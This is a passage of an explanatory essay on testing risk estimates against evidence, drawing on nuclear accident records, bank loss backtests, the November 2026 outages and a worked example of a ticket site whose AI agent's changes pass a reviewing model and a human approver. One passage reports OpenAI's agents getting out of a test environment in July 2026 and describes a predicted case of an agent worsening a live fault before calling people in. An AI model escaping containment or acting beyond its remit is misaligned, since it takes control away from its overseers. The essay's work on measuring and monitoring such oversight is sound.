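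A model-based system soon matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects for known biases. It did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better forecasts than the consensus alone.

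That makes language models more credible as a source of estimates than they were in 2024. But agreement among SaferAI's five simulated experts is weak evidence, because they all ran on one model and varied less than the nine people did. A second round of estimates also didn't improve the simulated experts' answers much, although discussion usually helps human groups.

A good Brier score is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a forecaster says one in 1,000 for events that really happen one time in 100, the error adds only

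(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

to the average score. The gap between superforecasters and the public was about 300 times as large. A person or a model could therefore match the best forecasters in a tournament and still underestimate rare events tenfold.

The ticket company can look for this error in small events that happen often enough to count. Before each change goes live, it could ask its experts and a language model how likely the change is to trigger the rollback. If they estimate one in 1,000 for 2,000 of the year's changes, about two of those should trigger it. If 20 do, the company will know within a year that these estimates are about ten times too low.

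## Comparing projections with what happened, and correcting them

Rollbacks are common, so the ticket company can check its estimates of them within a year. Checking a projection of rare disasters takes a much longer record. Nuclear power has such a record, with more than 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Banks have a different kind of record, because they project their losses every day and soon learn what they lost.

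### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers project the rate of core damage, meaning damage to the fuel severe enough to endanger the public if the radioactive material escaped. Raju counts eight such accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about 5 per 10,000 reactor-years. For three newer designs, the makers or the operator estimated between 1 and 7 per 10 million reactor-years.

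The count is debatable. Treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident reduces it to six. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves out smaller fuel melts and counts five. Other published estimates of the accident rate range from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 a year, still more than 100 times the makers' figures.

However, none of the eight accidents happened in a reactor of the three newer designs. Raju tried to allow for progress by assuming that safety had improved steadily, by up to 50 times since the early commercial reactors. Even then, the calculated chance that the true rate was as low as the makers' highest figure was about 3 in 10¹⁶. But the makers' highest figure is more than 700 times lower than the historical average, so a limit of 50 rules out most of the claimed improvement in advance. Raju's result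 is therefore strong evidence that the makers' figures don't apply to the reactors that produced the record, but much weaker evidence about the new designs.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) object to this kind of comparison in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, published by the US regulator, the NRC. They argue that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Estimates for individual US plants range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, and operators have changed the plants many times since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

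That accident is the only one in about 3,840 reactor-years at US plants of the current type. From this record, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range for the accident rate of 1 to 80 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which overlaps the plant estimates. Those estimates average about 5 in 100,000, and at that rate the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 17%. The US record is therefore consistent with the estimates but doesn't confirm them, because the true rate could be many times higher.

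| Rate of core damage | Per reactor-year | Accidents to expect in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's figure for the Russian VVER in India | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 |
| Maker's figure for the Westinghouse AP1000 | 5 in 10 million | 0.008 |
| Maker's figure for the French EPR | 7 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| Average of recent US plant estimates | 5 in 100,000 | 0.8 |
| Raju's count | 5 in 10,000 | 8 (observed) |

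If the average US estimate applied to every reactor in the world, eight accidents would be about ten times the expected number. Either reactors elsewhere and in earlier decades were more dangerous, or the US estimates are too low, or both. The accident record isn't enough to tell which.

### Where the nuclear estimates went wrong

Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts used for individual components generally agree with operating records, which is unsurprising because analysts take the rates from such records. Estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably close for four of the five types that the NRC checked, and the fifth had too little data. When analysts had only expert judgement to estimate how often an accident sequence would begin, their early estimates were higher than later statistics.

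The larger gaps were in which scenarios the analyses covered. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, and analysts developed detailed fire models afterwards. A French study later found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or running at low power could be about as high as at full power, and the NRC then began to study those conditions. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses at US plants between 2000 and 2010. Anyone who had treated Fukushima's backup generators as independent would have missed the risk that a tsunami could disable several of them at once.

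In past studies, the ranges that analysts put around their results usually reflected only uncertainty about the inputs. The top of the range was typically ten or more times the bottom, but even that left out errors in the model's structure and any scenario outside the study.

The error therefore seems to come mainly from missing scenarios and shared causes of failure, while the data on individual parts are fairly good. Correcting it doesn't always raise the estimated total risk, because operators also fix the weaknesses that analysts find. In the mid-1990s, US studies implied about a 1% chance per year of core damage at a reactor somewhere in the country, and the figure is now about 0.5%. Siu and colleagues attribute the drop to both safer plants and better models.

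Given the nuclear record, the ticket company has reason to trust each safeguard's measured miss rate more than the projected chance that all three miss the same change.

### Bank losses

A bank's value-at-risk is an estimate of its worst likely loss over a set period. A one-day figure of $10 million at 99% means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. To backtest the estimate, the bank compares it with each day's actual result and counts the days when it lost more, which are called breaches. A correct estimate should produce about 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days.

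International banking rules sort banks by this count. Up to four breaches a year is acceptable, five to nine raises doubts about the model, and ten or more means it is almost certainly wrong. If breaches are independent, a correct model would reach ten breaches in a year less than once every 3,000 years.

The Swiss bank UBS reported 50 breaches in 2008, 20 times the expected number, after 29 in 2007. Its model relied on past price movements, and markets moved far more during the financial crisis than in the years before it.

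In normal times, banks have made the opposite error and overstated their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Losses exceeded the banks' estimates on two days, when they would have exceeded a correct estimate on about 74. The researchers attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to the way the banks combined their risks, which gave too little weight to how often a loss in one part of the business coincides with a gain in another. This is direct evidence that people can overestimate a combined risk by assuming too much dependence between its parts.

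Counting breaches doesn't measure their size, so a bank with two breaches a year passes the test even if one of them ruins the bank. Backtesting at 99% also checks losses expected two or three times a year, and it gives little information about a loss expected once a century.

The ticket company could use the same method for its database. Each day it would estimate a response time that the database should exceed on only one day in 100, then count the days when the database exceeded it. If those are all sale days, the estimate is wrong for sales, even if the yearly total looks right.

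### The outages of November 2026

AI systems in use have no comparable record, but a series of failures in US computer systems in November 2026 gives some idea of what a projection would have to cover. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that organisations gave:

| Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
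|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | Transactions were late | A software bug |
| United Airlines | Departures were late | A system outage |
| Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
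| National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages went offline | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

Microsoft's outage is a well-documented case of interacting failures. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a defect made some of the servers that connect users to their email freeze under heavy load. Three conditions coincided on 12 November: some capacity was offline for maintenance, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could have handled all three at once without the defect, but because of it they began to freeze, and the system sent their traffic to other servers, which then froze too. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global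 Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, more than 80% of these servers had frozen in less than two hours.

Several safeguards failed to prevent or contain the outage. The faulty change began going live in July and ran for more than three months without trouble. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. A barrier meant to keep the failure within one part of the network did not work, and the normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. The waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again when engineers restarted them.

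The ticket site's night-time change follows almost the same course. A covering array for groups of four conditions would have combined the maintenance, the Teams traffic, the peak load and the newer machines. But Microsoft's testers would first have had to list the newer machines as a condition.

The FAA's failure involved a new router, a device that directs data through a network. Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* reports that the agency had tested the router for a year. The transport secretary said the router had worked well 68 times before one unit began flooding the network. By the rule of three, 68 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. According to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*, the surge of connection attempts affected 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Some radios and radar kept working,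 so controllers could still track the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. The FAA had not found the underlying cause when these accounts appeared.

### Whether AI was to blame

Microsoft said that AI tools did not cause its outage. The argument about AI mostly concerns the banks and the NSA. The suggested indirect link is that AI models find security flaws much faster than people can, so organisations hurry to fix them before attackers exploit them, and some fixes break other things.

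Several officials and executives have given this explanation. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on fixes that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked both the NSA and bank outages to botched fixes (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report that bank executives and the NSA told Congress the same thing, although the newspaper's three sources were anonymous. Bank of America's chief executive also blamed security fixes for recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

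Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, disagrees. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), she says these were cascading failures of a decades-old kind and had nothing to do with writing code with AI.

Both sides could be right, because an old kind of failure can become more frequent when engineers make more changes. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If the same staff test eight times as many fixes, each fix gets an eighth of the time. The ticket site's approver would have the same problem if the agent started proposing many more changes. An alert about widely used software is also a shared cause of failures, because it leads many organisations to make hurried changes in the same week.

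For the banks, though, the evidence comes from statements, not published technical reports, and a bank may find it easier to blame urgent security work than its own mistakes. Experts also disagree about how long the problem will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the large number of fixes should peak and then decline. If he is right, a projection that treats November 2026 as typical will be too high for later years.

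AI agents have also caused harm more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had security incidents. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts a different kind of failure, in which an agent responsible for repairing a live system meets a problem it can't solve, makes it worse, and brings in people only after several failed attempts. Those people would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did. The ticket company can plan for this by blocking further changes from its agent once an outage begins.

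### Why incident databases don't give rates

Several public databases now collect reports of harm involving AI. They are useful for finding scenarios, but nobody can yet use them to work out how often an AI system fails.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Raju could divide by reactor-years, and Waymo can divide by miles, but there is no public total of the changes AI agents make or the hours they run. If a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, but agents did four times as much work in the second year, the rate fell by half.

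The number of failures is also uncertain. Databases that rely on news coverage omit most of the failures that companies fix quietly, and they rarely include near misses. A company may refuse to disclose its figures, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut.

Even with full disclosure, people would have to agree on what to count. It isn't clear whether the NSA's outage belongs in a database of AI incidents, because the AI may only have found the flaw that someone else fixed badly. Records of nuclear accidents have the same problem, since Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three.

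Reports from the public can mislead too. Walker notes that the website Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. Yet the 30 days before had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The two counts would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the internet had become less reliable.

### Learning from near misses

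A company can learn more from its own records, particularly from precursors. A precursor is an event that did no serious harm but would have done if something else had gone wrong as well. Nuclear analysts estimate, for each precursor, the chance that it would have led to core damage. They add up these chances and divide by the reactor-years:

estimated accident rate = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …) / reactor-years.

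For example, if two precursors occur in 200 reactor-years, one with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage and the other with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chances add up to 0.011. Dividing that by 200 gives an estimated core damage rate of 5.5 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to US plants and found that the estimated rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The recent figures support plant estimates below 1 in 10,000 a year. This improvement is also twice the largest that Raju allowed for, but it applies only to the United States. Three reactors were badly damaged at Fukushima, in Japan, as late as 2011.

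The result is not fully independent of the projections it supports, because analysts estimate the chances with the same kind of model. If the model leaves out a way for a precursor to become an accident, the estimated chance will be too low. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not fully capture rare events more extreme than those a plant's designers planned for. The method can also overestimate the chance of an accident. Analysts gave Three Mile Island a chance of 1 because the accident happened, although the valve that stuck open could have closed.

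On the ticket site, a precursor might be a bad change that gets past the reviewing model and the approver before the rollback undoes it. If the first two safeguards fail independently, about one bad change a year (100 × 0.1 × 0.1) should get past both. Suppose the company finds six in a year, all caught by the rollback. With independent safeguards, a count that high would occur less than once in 1,000 years.

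If the rollback fails one time in ten, six such changes a year would lead to an average of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 harmful changes a year, six times the original projection. The company learns this without any customer being harmed. If it had counted only harmful changes, it would probably have learned nothing, because at a rate of 0.6 a year, more than half of years have none.

The estimate assumes that the rollback fails one time in ten. If most of the six changes happened during traffic surges, when the rollback fails more often, that figure is too low. The company should replay each change on a copy of the site, under the conditions at the time and under slightly worse ones, and record how often the rollback works.

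### Leading indicators

One measurement that can warn of trouble even before a near miss is the override rate, or how often a person overrules an AI system. If the projection is right, the reviewing model will miss about ten bad changes a year, and the approver will catch nine of them. If the approver overrules the model on only two bad changes in a year, chance probably isn't the reason.

A low override rate can mean that the model has improved and leaves fewer mistakes for the approver to catch, or that the approver has started to trust it without looking. The company can find out which by planting a few bad changes that it knows the model will pass. If the approver passes them too, the safeguard has weakened.

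Queue length is another useful indicator because it grows before anyone makes a mistake. If the agent starts to propose 20 changes a day instead of 14, either the queue grows by six a day or the approver spends less time on each change. The company should therefore record both queue length and review time per change, since the approver can keep the queue short by reading less.

An indicator is worth watching only if it predicts harm. The company could compare how often the approver misses planted faults in weeks with long queues and in weeks with short ones. If the rate is the same in both, a long queue delays changes but doesn't make them more dangerous. If the rate doubles, the company can use the higher figure in the event tree for busy weeks. It should also decide beforehand what to do at each queue length, such as stopping the agent's non-urgent proposals once the queue exceeds a day's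 work, because people will find reasons to let the queue grow during a busy week.

### Updating after a model change

NRC guidance recommends Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier estimate with new data, weighting each by how much evidence it contains. Old data remain useful for parts that stay the same, such as a type of pump, but much of the old evidence may no longer apply when a supplier replaces an AI model.

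Suppose the ticket site's reviewing model missed 40 of 400 planted faults. The supplier then replaces it, and the new model misses 9 of the first 50. There are three ways to estimate the new miss rate:

| Treatment of the old test | Calculation | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | (40 + 9) / (400 + 50) | 10.9% |
| Worth only 20 cases | (2 + 9) / (20 + 50) | 15.7% |
| No weight | 9 / 50 | 18% |

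Giving the old test full weight hides most of the apparent deterioration. It should still get some weight, because earlier models had a miss rate of about 10%, which makes it somewhat more likely that the new one was unlucky in its first 50 cases. The right weight depends on how much previous replacements changed the miss rate. Counting the old test as 20 cases is reasonable if replacements typically changed the rate by six or seven percentage points, but the test should count for more if the rate barely changed.

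The company also has to remeasure how often the safeguards miss the same changes. A new reviewing model could miss fewer faults overall but more of the ones that the approver misses, which would make the site less safe. Until the company has these results, it could have a second person review the riskiest changes.

### Allowing for a faulty analysis

A careful projection can still contain a mistake that nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. They were concerned with very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. In such cases, the chance that the argument for safety is wrong can be much larger than the risk it gives. The total is

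P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(faulty) × P(harm if faulty).

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the analysis is faulty, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. Then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. About ten of the eleven come from the possibility of error. If the engineers refine the model until it gives one in a billion, the total falls only to 10 in a million. If an independent check halves the chance that the analysis is faulty, the total falls to 6 in a million, so the check is worth more than any further refinement.

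The same calculation is a fairer way to use the nuclear record. The French EPR's maker estimated a rate of about 7 in 10 million a year. If there is a 10% chance that this analysis is faulty, and the reactor would then be no safer than the historical average, the combined rate is about 5 in 100,000 a year. That is 75 times the maker's figure and close to the average for US plants. If the chance of a faulty analysis is only 1%, the combined rate is about 6 in a million.

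Both added numbers are judgements, and a pessimist can use them to make almost any risk look serious. A faulty analysis only removes a reason for thinking the event unlikely, so the second half of the formula should use the risk people would have estimated without the analysis. A mistake can also make the original estimate too high, as it did for the Canadian banks. But for risks as small as one in a million, correcting an error can raise the estimate by far more than it can lower it.

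On the ticket site, suppose the experts see a 20% chance that the safeguards are not independent, with 1.1 harmful changes a year if so, as in the beta-factor model with β at 0.1. The projection becomes

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.3

harmful changes a year, three times the original figure. If the company can accept only 0.1, a more precise measurement of each safeguard's miss rate won't help. It has to find out whether the safeguards are independent, or limit the damage in case they are not.

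### Margins, staged release and looser coupling

A margin is spare capacity, time or strength that a system has beyond what the projection requires. Engineers who check one problem at a time tend to make it too small. Suppose the ticket site's servers run at 70% of capacity at the busiest time of the day. Three problems could then arise:

| Problem | Load as a share of available capacity |
|---|---|
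| 14% of servers are offline | 81% |
| Another service's traffic adds 20% to the load | 84% |
| Repeated attempts add 5% to the load | 74% |
| All three | 103% |

The site can handle any one of these problems but not all three at once. It needs about 14% more servers to keep 10% of its working capacity free when they coincide. The company can see that this may be a cheap precaution without knowing how likely the combination is.

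Staged release, in which a change reaches a few servers before the rest, reduces the damage even if the analysis is wrong. It cuts the harm from each bad change by the same share, whether 0.1 or 1.1 such changes get past the safeguards each year.

But a change can pass through every stage without meeting the conditions that make it dangerous. Microsoft's faulty fix reached its systems over several weeks, and the outage came months later. The company should therefore end each stage once the change has run under specific conditions, such as a sale with some servers offline, rather than after a fixed number of days. If those conditions are rare, it can create them at a quiet hour, with engineers ready to stop the test. It also needs a quick way to undo old changes as well as recent ones.

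Security fixes make this harder, because attackers may exploit a flaw while the company waits for the next sale. For an urgent fix, the company might shorten the stage to a few hours but keep some servers on the old version with the flawed feature switched off, so that it still has working servers if the fix fails under load.

Looser coupling helps when a failure gets through anyway. After its outage, Microsoft planned to split its email server capacity into separate partitions, shrink the zones that can fail together, and change how Teams traffic moves when something fails, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*. On about 60 similar routers, the FAA switched off the function suspected of flooding its network. The ticket company could let each server retry only once, after a longer wait, so that a slow database has time to recover.

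Looser coupling requires more spare capacity. If the company divides its servers into four groups that can't take over each other's traffic, a failure in one group affects only a quarter of customers. But a group that runs out of capacity can no longer send traffic to the other three, so each needs its own spare servers. Without them, the company would probably have fewer large outages but more small ones.
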